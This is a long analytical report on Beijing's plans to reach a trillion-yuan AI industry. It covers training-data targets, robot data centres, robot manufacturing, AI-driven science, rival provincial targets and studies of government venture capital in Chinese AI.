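Chatbots and video generators learn mostly from existing text and film. Robots have no comparable archive, so companies have to record much of the training data themselves. Beijing's action plan calls for more than 100 petabytes of new high-quality data in about two years, according to 中国城市报. The city should reach this volume fairly easily, but volume is a poor guide to whether the data will improve robots or scientific models. Robots will probably account for only about 1 percent of the extra 550 billion yuan in revenue that Beijing needs by 2027, and scientific research probably for less.

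### How much data 100 petabytes is

Very little of the 100 petabytes can be text, so most of it must be video, images and measurements. A token takes up roughly four bytes, so 100 petabytes of text would contain about 25,000 trillion tokens, or 1,250 times the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a large training run. At five megabits a second, a common rate for high-definition video, 100 petabytes would hold about 44 million hours, or 5,000 years, of footage.

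However, the size of the same footage depends heavily on compression. An hour of high-definition video takes about 2.25 gigabytes at that rate but 670 gigabytes uncompressed. A robot data centre in Yizhuang can record 180,000 hours a year. With one camera, that would come to 0.4 petabytes compressed or about 120 petabytes uncompressed. One centre could therefore meet the city's whole target or less than half a percent of it, depending on whether it compresses its files.

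Some valuable data adds very little to a total measured in petabytes. In June the city's economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) published a list of datasets that organisations want, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026). One entry is for 30,000 hours of recorded speech in dialects such as those of Wenzhou and Wuhan. At the minimum sound quality in the request, the recordings would take up about 3.5 terabytes, so the city would need nearly 29,000 such collections to reach 100 petabytes.

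Beijing's 100-petabyte target is also small by national standards. China had more than 890 petabytes of high-quality datasets at the end of 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025). By late August 2026 it had over 1,815 petabytes, up 89 percent since March, GDN Online (2026) reports. At that pace the country adds 100 petabytes about every 18 days. The mid-year total of 1,565 petabytes was about 547 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), so Beijing's target is about 35 times those holdings. There seems to be no public count of how much the city has added since January.

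### Who decides whether data is good

The national definition is stricter than the volume target. The draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026) requires a high-quality industrial dataset to be ready for training and to improve the models or devices that use it. Evaluators are supposed to check the data itself, such as the accuracy of its labels, and then see how well models perform after training on it. The final version came out in June with six lines of work, including one on quality, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026).

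The draft encourages qualified organisations to evaluate datasets with common standards and tools, so that one evaluation counts everywhere in China. No single office certifies datasets. Until this shared system works, an organisation that reports a dataset probably has a lot of freedom to call it high-quality.

Beijing plans to write its own data quality rules for key industries as part of an action plan on industrial data that the economy bureau issued on 2 December (Beijing Business Today, *北京将建成200个高精尖产业高质量数据集*, 2026). By 2028 the city wants 200 high-quality datasets serving 100 industry models and agents. This target is more useful than one set in petabytes because it at least requires someone to use the data. At the national average of about 14 terabytes each, 200 datasets would total only about 3 petabytes.

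Buyers can describe the data they want much more precisely than governments do. The June list has 65 entries, including 16 for robots and world models (models that predict how a physical scene will change) and 19 for medicine. One buyer of robot data wants 99 percent of labels to be correct. Another buyer wants science exam questions that a chosen model answers correctly no more than 45 percent of the time. This limit is a good test of whether the questions can teach the model anything, although the same questions will no longer meet it once the model improves.

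### How the city makes data available

Companies often cannot train on the most useful data because it contains personal details or business secrets. 北京青年报 reports that Beijing has tried to deal with this through China's first AI data-training base and a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting with its own rules. Under the December plan, a sandbox laboratory will supervise data from when it enters until a product leaves. For example, a hospital could bring in patient scans, and a developer could train a model on them and take away only the model. The model would still need testing, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them.

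The city also encourages internet platforms to remove personal details from high-quality data and, on certain conditions, sell access to research institutes and companies. Platforms have a reason to refuse, since their data gives them an advantage over competing model developers. To help with the cost, the city and its districts issue data vouchers, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

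Companies can also record data as an asset in their accounts. A firm that spends 1 million yuan on a dataset it expects to use for five years can then deduct 200,000 yuan from its profit each year instead of the full million at once. It may also be able to borrow against the data. Neither step adds revenue, so this policy brings the one-trillion-yuan target closer only if it persuades firms to build datasets they can sell.

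The amounts are small so far. By the end of 2025, 27 listed companies in Beijing had recorded data as an asset in their accounts, more than in any other Chinese city or province, according to the credit-rating agency Dagong's *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (2026). A sewage company recorded 1.05 million yuan for models of treatment plants and figures on water use. A property company recorded 1.01 million yuan for data on energy and parking. Beijing's data exchange had handled more than 17 billion yuan in trades by April 2026, but that total is cumulative and covers all kinds of data.

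China's market for AI training datasets was worth 12.29 billion yuan in 2025, 环球网 reports. If it doubled by 2027 and Beijing firms made every additional sale, those sales would provide about 2 percent of the extra revenue Beijing needs to reach one trillion yuan.

Collecting so much data also raises a political objection. In *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, Hoffman (2026) ties the national push for high-quality datasets to the state's aims of social control and national security. A planned national platform would leave the data in different places but manage it as one system. The draft national plan prohibits the illegal collection of sensitive data, but companies may still hesitate to join if they think officials could use their data for something other than AI.

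### How the Yizhuang centre records robot data

A language model can learn from a recipe, but a robot has to learn how hard to grip an egg. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics records this kind of data in a hall of nearly 6,000 square metres in Yizhuang. It has more than 150 robots of 40 types and about 30 imitation settings, including homes, shops, factories and a chemistry laboratory. China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026) and Yicai's *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026) describe the work:

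1. Staff break a task into parts and write a standard procedure for it.
2. A worker performs the task, either by steering a robot remotely or by wearing a headband or other sensors. In the kitchen, a robot picks up a cloth and wipes the stove, which takes less than a minute.
3. The worker resets the scene and repeats the task many times while the shape, colour, number and position of the objects change.
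4. Software cleans, labels and checks the recordings overnight. People inspect a small sample, and workers repeat tasks that they recorded badly.
5. A model team trains on the data and tests the result on a real robot.
6. If the robot later fails at work, the centre analyses the problem and records more examples of that situation.

The recordings include grip force, the path of the movement and the position of the objects. A worker on an eight-hour shift records about six hours of data, of which three or four remain after three rounds of checks. At 3.5 hours a day and 250 days a year, the centre would need about 200 workers to produce 180,000 usable hours. It has enough robots to do this, since each would need to produce only about 1,200 usable hours a year.

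The centre has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers, and more than 70 percent of its capacity serves companies and research institutes, according to 京报网. At full capacity, those customers should receive more than 10,000 hours a month. Yet 北京日报 reported nearly 30,000 hours in early September, and 京报网 reported the same figure in mid-November. Either officials were repeating an old number or the centre was running well below capacity.

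The centre also publishes an open dataset, RoboMIND, which contains more than 300,000 recorded movements by two-armed robots, covering over 700 tasks. A university laboratory that cannot afford 150 robots can now train on these recordings. The dataset has passed 20 million downloads, though that figure must include many repeats or separate files, because there are far fewer than 20 million robot developers.

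### Whether more hours make better robots

The centre wants to reach 1 million hours of data. At full capacity, recording the remaining hours would take more than five years, unless the centre expands or collects more data from people wearing sensors in homes and factories. Shi Mingwei, who manages the centre's data products, told China Youth Daily that 10,000 hours of high-quality data might be worth more than a million repetitive hours. A robot learns little from one more recording of a task it has already seen a thousand times, such as lifting the same cup from the same table, and needs recordings with different cups and tables and some failed attempts.

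Shi sells carefully checked data, so it suits him to say this. More surprisingly, Xia Hualin, who runs the centre, told Yicai that it was not yet clear whether training on such large amounts of data would produce good models, and that only real use would show it. The centre reported that more than 95 percent of its data for one large customer passed inspection, but a flawless recording may not teach a robot anything new.

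Zhang Yufeng, the head of robot maker 无界动力, told Yicai that workers in data centres move slowly because no production line is waiting for them, and that imitation settings lack the randomness of real ones. His company therefore gets only a small part of its robot data from such centres. A better test of Shi's claim would be to train one model on 10,000 varied hours and an identical one on a million repetitive hours, then test both on tasks absent from their training data.

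Recording people directly is cheaper. A centre in Shijingshan switched to this method in September. Its technical supplier says the new recordings are better, faster to make and usable on many brands of robot, 北京日报 reports. Filming in people's own homes is cheaper still. One woman in Shandong earns about 120 yuan for six hours of filming her housework, according to a contributor to 钛媒体. At that rate, about 20 yuan an hour, a million hours would cost about 20 million yuan in wages. But phone video shows only how a hand moves, not how hard it presses.

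China Youth Daily says robots may need around 10 million hours of real data for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's. China had more than 70 robot training centres in use by June. If each matched Yizhuang's capacity, they could record that much in under a year, but many repeat each other's tasks. CAICT found that the centres' real capacity was limited, their data too uniform and their business model not yet sustainable.

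These centres also buy robots. Another 钛媒体 contributor argues that they turn local subsidies into purchase orders and have made local governments the biggest customers for robots. If all 70 centres had 150 robots each, they would own about 10,500, compared with the more than 40,000 humanoids that Chinese companies shipped in the first half of 2026. Public buyers could therefore be important to the industry even if they don't account for most sales. But cities' purchases of robots to produce training data are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by factories that need them for work.

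### The Lingyi factory and Galbot's shop robots

Lingyi, an electronics manufacturer, has opened a robot factory in Yizhuang with a planned capacity of 10,000 sets in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. 京报网 reports that it takes about 40 hours to assemble parts into modules, join the modules into a robot, install the software and test it. Final assembly takes about 15 minutes. If one robot left the line every 15 minutes, a single shift could finish about 8,000 a year, so the goal for 2026 is technically reasonable. To make 500,000 a year, the factory would need about 14 such lines running day and night.

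The factory would also need customers. By May, Lingyi was working with more than 20 leading Chinese humanoid companies and had letters of intent from several firms for assembly and testing. A letter of intent is usually not a firm order, and 京报网 gives no figure for robots sold. The industry ministry expects China to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. By 2030, this factory alone would have capacity for about five times that number.

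Galbot, a Beijing robot maker, has a robot in daily use at a FamilyMart shop in Zhongguancun. It fetches sausages, takes drinks from the fridge and makes coffee, and the shop includes it in the staff rota. The company also has automated kiosks at more than 150 sites across China. According to Beijing Youth Daily, the time its robot needed to pick up a cup of coffee fell from 46 seconds in August 2025 to 18 seconds within a year.

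The newspaper also says that a single kiosk handles several thousand orders a day. At 18 seconds each, 3,000 orders would keep one robot busy nonstop for 15 hours, so the figure may describe the busiest sites or kiosks with more than one robot. If all 150 sites averaged 2,000 orders a day at 15 yuan each, they would take in about 1.6 billion yuan a year, or 0.3 percent of the revenue gap, and much of that would pay for the coffee and snacks.

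Factories and warehouses are probably a better market. Galbot's wheeled S1 can carry 50 kilograms and works around the clock on production lines at the battery maker CATL and the carmaker BAIC. 星动纪元, whose robots sort about 1,200 parcels an hour, close to human speed, has begun delivering orders for around a thousand units. Those orders are stronger evidence of demand than sporting results such as the 100 metres that the centre's Tiangong robot ran in 8.64 seconds.

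### What robots could add by 2027

Beijing's earlier targets for robots are modest. 北京市科委's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* calls for total production of more than 10,000 robots, 50 mass-produced models and 100 large-scale applications by 2027. Lingyi alone could reach the production target in about a year. The plan also calls for more than 100 key technical breakthroughs and at least 10 world-leading products, according to Cheng's *Dense ecosystem sees Beijing emerge as China's AI capital* (2026). Officials will have to decide what counts as a breakthrough.

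Beijing firms publish few prices, so a rough estimate has to rely on a competitor's. Unitree, a Hangzhou company, launched its small G1 humanoid at 99,000 yuan and sold the larger H1 for about 650,000. At those prices, one year's sales would be worth:

| Robots sold by Beijing firms in 2027 | At 99,000 yuan | At 650,000 yuan | Share of the 550 billion yuan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Lingyi's planned capacity for 2026) | 1 billion yuan | 6.5 billion yuan | 0.2 to 1.2 percent |
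| 30,000 (a plausible middle case) | 3 billion yuan | 19.5 billion yuan | 0.5 to 3.5 percent |
| 100,000 (China's expected output for 2026) | 9.9 billion yuan | 65 billion yuan | 1.8 to 12 percent |

If Beijing firms sold 30,000 robots at an average of 200,000 yuan, their revenue would be 6 billion yuan, or about 1 percent of the gap. Parts and assembly would add to that total, since industry scale includes sales between companies, but falling prices would reduce it.

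The city also hopes to build a robot cluster worth 100 billion yuan, but the plan sets no date for it. Reaching 100 billion yuan in sales in one year would take about 1 million robots at the lower price or 154,000 at the higher one. A Beijing company may sell far more robots than anyone now expects, but it would have to start very soon to affect the 2027 figures.

### Automated laboratories and scientific models

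Before the January action plan, Beijing had a plan for AI in scientific research, which Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) describes as the first by any local government in China. It called for at least 10 high-quality scientific databases with over 10 million users by 2027, the use of AI in at least five fields and more than eight model applications.

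A newer plan for 2026 to 2028 centres on automated laboratories, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026). The plan has 18 tasks and six priority fields: high-energy physics, materials, medicine, life sciences, quantum technology, and crop and livestock breeding. The city's summary includes a planned grading system for the laboratories but no numerical targets for discoveries or savings.

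In an automated laboratory, a model might suggest 20 recipes for a battery material. Robots mix and test them, and the model uses the results, including the failures, to choose the next 20. Officials call this a loop between the "dry lab", for computation, and the "wet lab", for physical experiments. It can save a lot of time if robots can do the tests quickly, but a faster model helps much less if each test takes six months.

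The plan combines basic theory with general scientific models and specialised ones for each field. The best-known general models from Beijing are the Deep Potential Atom (DPA) series, developed by the Beijing Institute of AI for Science, Sugon's partner in the planned second 100,000-card system. DPA calculates the forces between atoms for more than 90 chemical elements, so researchers can simulate how a material behaves before they make it.

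With common quantum methods, computing time rises with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a system 10 times as large takes about 1,000 times as long. A model like DPA learns from many such calculations and then estimates the forces directly, in a time that rises roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps, so this can make an otherwise impossible project feasible. The estimates may be poor for materials very different from those in the training data.

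The latest version, DPA4, took first place on two international leaderboards for AI in materials science, 北京青年报 reports. Such leaderboards generally compare a model's predictions with known calculations, so a high rank does not show that anyone can manufacture a new material cheaply. BAAI says its drug-discovery model, OpenComplex 2.5, beats leading international tools on several measures, but a drug still has to go through years of trials.

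水木东方, a medical-robot centre in Haidian that helps research teams turn prototypes into products, says it cut the development time for a blood-vessel surgery robot from the usual 40 months or more to 18. At that speed, a team that began in January 2026 would finish in mid-2027 and would still need approval from the medical regulator before it could sell anything.

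## Competing local targets, and the evidence on whether such plans work

Beijing is competing with other local governments for the same companies and customers. Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces next to Shanghai, also have trillion-yuan AI targets for 2027. Together with the smaller targets of Guangdong and Shandong, the five targets total 3.64 trillion yuan, about one and a half times the size China's whole core AI industry would reach by then if it kept growing at 40 percent a year. At that rate, some of these governments will miss their targets unless they are counting much more than the core industry. Research on earlier programmes suggests that public money can help young AI firms, but mostly where private investors are scarce, and Beijing has many private investors.

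### The rival targets

| Place | Latest figure, in billion yuan | Target, in billion yuan | Date | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | About 450 (2025) | Over 1,000 | About the end of 2027 | Core AI industry |
| Jiangsu | No figure | Over 1,000 | 2027 | "AI industry" |
| Zhejiang | No figure | Over 1,000, then over 1,200 | 2027 and 2030 | Core AI revenue of larger firms |
| Shanghai | Over 637 (2025) | No figure | No date | Output of 394 larger AI firms |
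| Pudong, a district of Shanghai | Over 160 (mid-2025) | Over 200 | Mid-2028 | Core AI industry |
| Guangdong | Over 300 (2025) | 440 | 2027 | Core AI industry in 2025; "AI sector" in the target |
| Shandong | No figure | Over 200 | 2027 | Core AI industry |
| Chongqing | No figure | Over 250 | 2030 | Core industries of the "smart economy" |

"Larger" firms are those above an official size threshold, generally 20 million yuan in annual revenue for manufacturers. The Jiangsu target comes from 环球网, and the Zhejiang targets come from Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) gives the Shanghai total, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong to add 1,000 AI firms in next three years* (2025) covers Pudong. Asia Business Outlook reports Guangdong's target, and ET Net reports Shandong's.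 Chongqing published its own target in its AI plan for 2026 to 2030.

Some of these targets are easy. Pudong needs growth of only about 8 percent a year. Guangdong needs 21 percent, and its core AI industry grew by more than 40 percent in 2025, according to *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent* (Li and Zheng, 2026). That growth met a goal, set a year earlier, of 300 billion yuan for 2025. Beijing needs much faster growth than Guangdong, at 49 percent a year.

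Guangdong's plan also shows how quickly AI targets go out of date. In 2024 the province planned to expand its computing power from 40 to 60 EFLOPS between 2025 and 2027, according to Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024). Beijing already had 60 EFLOPS by the end of 2025.

### Why the local totals do not add up

Local figures for the AI industry already add up to more than the national total. For 2025, Beijing reported 450 billion yuan, Guangdong 300 billion and Shanghai 637 billion, about 1,387 billion in all. The industry ministry counted only a little over 1,200 billion for the whole of China.

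Shanghai probably defines the AI industry more broadly than Beijing. Its 394 firms have average revenue of about 1.6 billion yuan, nine times the Beijing average, which suggests the city counts some large companies for which AI is only part of the business. Beijing also has more registered AI models (259 in late July, against Shanghai's 169 at the end of June), so Shanghai's larger total revenue does not show that it is ahead in AI.

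For 2027, the five targets can be compared with different rates of national growth from 1,200 billion yuan:

| National growth per year | National core industry in 2027, in billion yuan | Five local targets as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1,875 | 194 percent |
| 40 percent | 2,352 | 155 percent |
| 74 percent | 3,640 | 100 percent |

Even growth of 74 percent a year would leave nothing for Shanghai or the other 25 provincial-level regions. Adding Shanghai at its 2025 level, with no further growth, would raise the total to about 4.3 trillion yuan.

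Differences in definition probably explain much of the excess. China Electronics News (2026) reports that Zhejiang wants its makers of AI devices to earn over 500 billion yuan by 2027, and that the province counts AI phones, computers, home appliances and connected cars among these devices. If they count towards the trillion, they supply half of it. Shandong seems to use a different definition. It expects about 400 billion yuan from AI devices in 2026, twice its 2027 target for the whole core industry, so most of those devices must fall outside the core.

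Jiangsu's target refers to the "AI industry" without the word "core". The head of China's national planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, used the same broad term in March when he said the industry would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Huanqiu's *上海人工智能产业保持快速增长,企业产业规模突破6300亿元* (2026). The core industry would have to grow by 53 percent a year to reach that figure, so Zheng was probably including related industries, as the State Council did when it set a 10-trillion-yuan goal for them in 2017. If so, one trillion yuan would be an unremarkable share for Jiangsu, which produces about a tenth of China's GDP.

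First estimates can also change a lot. In January 2026 Shanghai estimated its 2025 total at over 550 billion yuan, up more than 30 percent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). By March the estimate had risen to over 630 billion yuan, and the growth rate to nearly 40 percent. A proportional revision would change a Beijing total of one trillion yuan by about 150 billion, so Beijing's first estimate in early 2028 may not show whether it met the target.

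Beijing and Shanghai could both count some of the same revenue. For example, a Beijing company might earn 10 billion yuan, including 3 billion from its Shanghai subsidiary. If Beijing counts the whole group and Shanghai counts the subsidiary, the two cities together report 13 billion. Statisticians can avoid this by assigning each legal entity to one place, but Beijing has not published the list of firms behind its total, so outsiders cannot check whether it does so.

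Sales between companies inflate revenue totals because the same money is counted more than once, and this can also happen across regions. When Moonshot, in Beijing, spends some of its revenue on computing from Alibaba, in Zhejiang, that money can appear in both places' totals.

### Why officials compete for AI companies

China's local leaders depend on higher Party officials for promotion, so they have good reason to show enthusiasm for whatever the national leadership favours. After President Xi Jinping gave instructions on AI in 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry them out, Lingua Sinica reports. Such public declarations of support are called *biaotai* in Chinese. In March 2026, Guangdong officials promised to spread AI across the province's economy one day after the national government presented its strategy, according to Reuters. This does not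 prove that AI targets win promotions, but an official who ignored AI would be taking a risk.

The national leadership also expects the top ten provinces, which produce over 60 percent of China's GDP, to "shoulder the burden" of growth, according to China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*.

Taxes are another motive. Local governments generally keep 40 percent of corporate income tax and half of value-added tax. A high-technology company with a taxable profit of 1 billion yuan pays 150 million in income tax at the reduced rate of 15 percent, and 60 million of that stays local. But most of Beijing's newly listed AI firms lose money and so pay no income tax. A city that attracts them gets jobs and some value-added tax now, but will collect income tax only if they become profitable.

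Officials may also hope for national money and projects. The State Council plans national bases for testing AI applications, and Beijing wants several. A city with many AI firms can make a stronger case for a base, and winning one helps it attract more firms.

Shanghai is an example of what cities offer AI companies. Its AI incubator, 模速空间, has 16 computing suppliers that offer start-ups "gift packs" of computing, and has attracted more than 150 large-model companies, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. At its annual AI conference in 2025, the city signed 32 projects worth over 45 billion yuan. Its Pudong district offers 2 million square metres of floor space and a seed fund of 2 billion yuan, though only 500 million in the first phase. If a Beijing company with revenue of 2 billion yuan moved to Shanghai, that revenue would count towards Shanghai's target instead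 of Beijing's, with no gain for China as a whole.

According to Trivium China's *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026), the national government is now cracking down on the subsidies and tax breaks that local governments use to attract investment, so they increasingly compete by offering infrastructure, cheap renewable power and places to test products. Beijing's five-year plan promises to regulate how officials court investors and to tackle "involution-style" competition, a Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts competitors without benefiting them. The change should help Beijing, because companies that care most about researchers and customers have less reason to leave when other cities cannot offer them subsidies, but it would hurt Beijing if cheap electricity became the main attraction.

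### What the national plans require

The main national policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It set no target in yuan, and wrote only that the core industries of the smart economy should "grow rapidly".

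The Chinese text does not specify whether the 70 percent rate refers to people, companies or devices, so it is unclear how anyone will measure it. Beijing and Chongqing have both copied the 90 percent goal for 2030. Matching the national average is a modest goal for Beijing, which wants to lead the world in AI.

The January 2026 national plan for AI in manufacturing has more precise goals for 2027. Xinhua lists three to five general-purpose models in deep use by manufacturers, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and two or three globally influential companies. Beijing's industrial data plan has a target of 200 datasets by 2028, twice the national number, although the two governments may count datasets differently.

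Neither national policy requires Beijing's AI industry to reach one trillion yuan. The State Council tells all local governments to carry out AI Plus, but according to local conditions, which leaves them free to specialise.

### Beijing's two-year date

Beijing's main five-year plan drops the January deadline and promises a trillion-yuan AI cluster only by 2030. The September plan for high-end industry comes closest to an official measure of progress towards that goal. One of its 17 indicators is the number of trillion-yuan industrial clusters, which the city expects to rise from three in 2025 to five in 2030. The main plan names AI and green energy as the two new ones. The indicator is an expected target, not a binding one, and the city would miss it if AI were still below one trillion yuan in 2030 and no other industry had taken its place.

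Shanghai's software and information services plan sets 2030 targets of about 4 trillion yuan in scale and 1.1 trillion in value added, with value added equal to about 28 percent of scale. At that ratio, one trillion yuan of AI revenue in Beijing would add roughly 275 billion yuan to GDP, close to the earlier illustration of 300 billion.

### What studies of government venture capital found

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on public investment in Chinese AI. It covers 1,863 government funds, as well as private investors, from 2000 to 2023. Most government money reaches companies through other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership. They identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions of 80 million registered companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics".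 Government funds had invested 184 billion dollars in 9,623 of the AI firms.

The researchers measured performance by the number of software products each firm had developed. At the time of investment, firms with private backing had produced three times as much software as those with government backing. Afterwards, the government-backed firms' output grew faster, rising by about 500 percent by the end of 2023. Beraja and colleagues point out that this does not fit the view that officials merely waste money or help their friends.

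The growth rate exaggerates the government funds' success, though, because their firms started from a lower base. For example, a government-backed firm that went from 2 products to 12 would grow by 500 percent, while a privately backed firm that went from 6 to 24 would grow by only 300 percent but add 18 products instead of 10. In the actual data, the privately backed firms had also produced more software in total by 2023. Product counts are also a poor measure of revenue, since a program that nobody buys counts as much as a best-seller.

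The study also found that, of the AI firms with both government and private investors, 71 percent had received government money first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors take government investment as a sign that a firm is promising or has official support. A less favourable explanation is that public money takes over the early rounds and pushes private investors into later ones. Citing earlier research, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) warns that abundant public money can crowd out more professional investors and create signs of a financial bubble.

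Beraja and colleagues have some evidence for their explanation. Private investors were much more likely to invest in a company after a government fund had chosen it directly than after government money had reached it through another fund. If private investors cared only about the cash, the route should have made little difference. But officials did not choose firms at random, and may have picked ones that private investors would have found anyway. The data may also overrepresent successful deals.

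Direct government investment attracted private money mainly to firms that had produced little software, about which investors knew little. Government funds were also relatively more common in poorer provinces, where some founders would otherwise have found no investor. Both findings fit the earlier point that Beijing's fund adds little when it joins a popular company's funding round.

Other research is less encouraging. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a review of earlier studies, reports that ventures seem to do worse when a wholly government-owned company manages the fund. That is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' results if public money helps but government managers choose or supervise ventures badly. Beraja and colleagues warn about corruption and do not claim that the gains justify the cost. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a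 summary of their work by Stanford's SCCEI, also says it is unresolved whether they do.

### Copied plans and unused computing

*中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究*, a 2025 study by Zhao Chengcheng of Shanghai University of Engineering Science, compared 84 local AI policies with 11 national ones and found that regions across China used a narrow and similar set of tools. To achieve technological leadership and modernise industry, they relied mostly on "supply" measures, which usually include money, training and infrastructure, and less on "demand" measures, such as government purchases. The study analysed policy documents, so it cannot show which policies worked.

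Xiamen's AI plan for 2025 to 2027 has a chapter comparing the port city with Tianjin, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Learning from other cities is sensible, but they may all build the same thing if they all draw the same lesson.

Xi raised this problem in July 2025, at a meeting on urban development. He complained that local governments always proposed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes the question from the front page of the People's Daily. A year later, Trivium China found that all 31 provincial five-year plans still named AI as a priority, while 28 named semiconductors and 27 named robotics. Local officials could hardly have left AI out, because the State Council ordered every region to carry out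 AI Plus a month after Xi spoke.

Duplication costs most in data centres. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to build a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a data centre that will eventually provide 30,000 P, as much as all of Beijing added in the first three quarters of 2026. Some experts told Chen that local governments might build too much.

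The industry ministry put the utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4 percent in mid-2026, according to Xinhua, so the national figures do not yet show a disaster. If that rate applies to AI computing, about 625 EFLOPS were unused, nearly seven times Beijing's capacity in September. But operators need some spare capacity for busy hours, and a national average can include both crowded and nearly empty centres. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July for lack of computing while others had spare cards. A small centre with older cards cannot easily help a company that needs thousands of fast ones in one place.

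The national government may soon intervene here too. Trivium China reports rumours that local governments can no longer build data centres below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts, and need approval for anything larger. The largest projects could go only to designated areas. Beijing's planned cluster would be far above these limits, since a 100,000-card system like Sugon's draws about 49 times the 2,500-kilowatt limit. Such rules would reduce waste elsewhere in China, but they could delay Beijing's cluster or determine where it is built.

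### What outside analysts conclude

American analysts generally expect China's industrial policy to help its AI companies. In *Full Stack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) conclude that it will probably speed up progress, particularly through support for research, talent and computing. RAND's *AI Race* (2025) notes that they also expect some waste. Beijing supports research, talent and computing, so this is good news for the city's technology, but it is weaker evidence that the city will meet its revenue target, because a better model does not necessarily bring in more money.

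The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, goes further in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), arguing that planning, huge state funding and a willingness to adapt have allowed China to overcome earlier policy failures. It describes the result as an "industrial commons", shared suppliers and skills that help many companies at once. Beijing's robot makers benefit from something like this when they buy motors and batteries from the suppliers of electric-car companies. Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026) also finds that state involvement has become broader and more systematic.

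One of the two main risks is that companies make more than people want to buy. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) warns that if Chinese factories keep producing more than the domestic market absorbs, they will have to export the surplus, and foreign governments may respond with tariffs. AI chips do not face this risk at present, because Chinese buyers want far more than they can get. The risk is greater for robots, given how much factory capacity companies are planning.

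The other risk is regulation. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving between growth and control, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technology and economy. Trivium China reports that in July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba took AI agent features offline until they could comply with new rules on human-like AI services. The rules address real psychological risks to users, but a national decision like this can interrupt a Beijing company's sales no matter how much the city supports it.

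### Whether the lessons of electric cars and solar panels apply

The best argument for this competition is that it has worked before. China makes most of the world's electric cars and solar panels, and rival local governments helped by providing land and loans and by buying the products themselves. Shenzhen, for example, had replaced all its roughly 16,000 city buses with electric ones by the end of 2017, which gave the local manufacturer BYD a large early market.

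Competition can succeed nationally even if most cities fail. If 20 cities each back a different company with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. China would then have a leading company, but 18 or 19 of the cities would probably have lost their money. A national success is therefore weak evidence that any particular city should join in. The failures are also costly when local support keeps unsuccessful companies in business and they sell below cost, as many Chinese solar and car makers have done.

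AI hardware fits this pattern reasonably well. Hefei's state investors backed the memory maker CXMT from its start in 2016, when few people thought China could compete in memory chips. CXMT went public in July 2026 and became the most valuable company on China's mainland stock markets, according to Xinhua. That success took about ten years, so it is encouraging evidence for Beijing's 15-year funds but not for its two-year revenue target.

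The argument is weaker for AI models. A car factory can supply only so many buyers, which leaves room for several winners, but a model company can serve the whole country from a few data centres. Many good Chinese models are also free to download, so a province that wants AI in its hospitals does not need a local model company. Cards also age quickly. A city that buys 1 billion yuan of cards with a useful life of five years loses 200 million yuan a year even if nobody uses them, so it cannot wait long for demand.

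City governments can still do what Shenzhen did with buses and become demanding early customers. Beijing's hospitals, courts and factories could give local companies regular income and tell them what does not work. Zhao's study suggests local governments have underused this approach.

Beijing is also much better suited to an AI industry than most of its rivals. It spends about 6 percent of its GDP on research and development, a very high share, and its companies can recruit from China's largest concentration of AI researchers. Xi's question was presumably not aimed at the capital. Xiao Hongwei, a researcher at an institute under the national planning agency, told Xinhua that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong were leading the industry because of their technology, talent and supply chains. If the national government does push weaker provinces to specialise in something else, Beijing should gain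 companies and customers without spending more.
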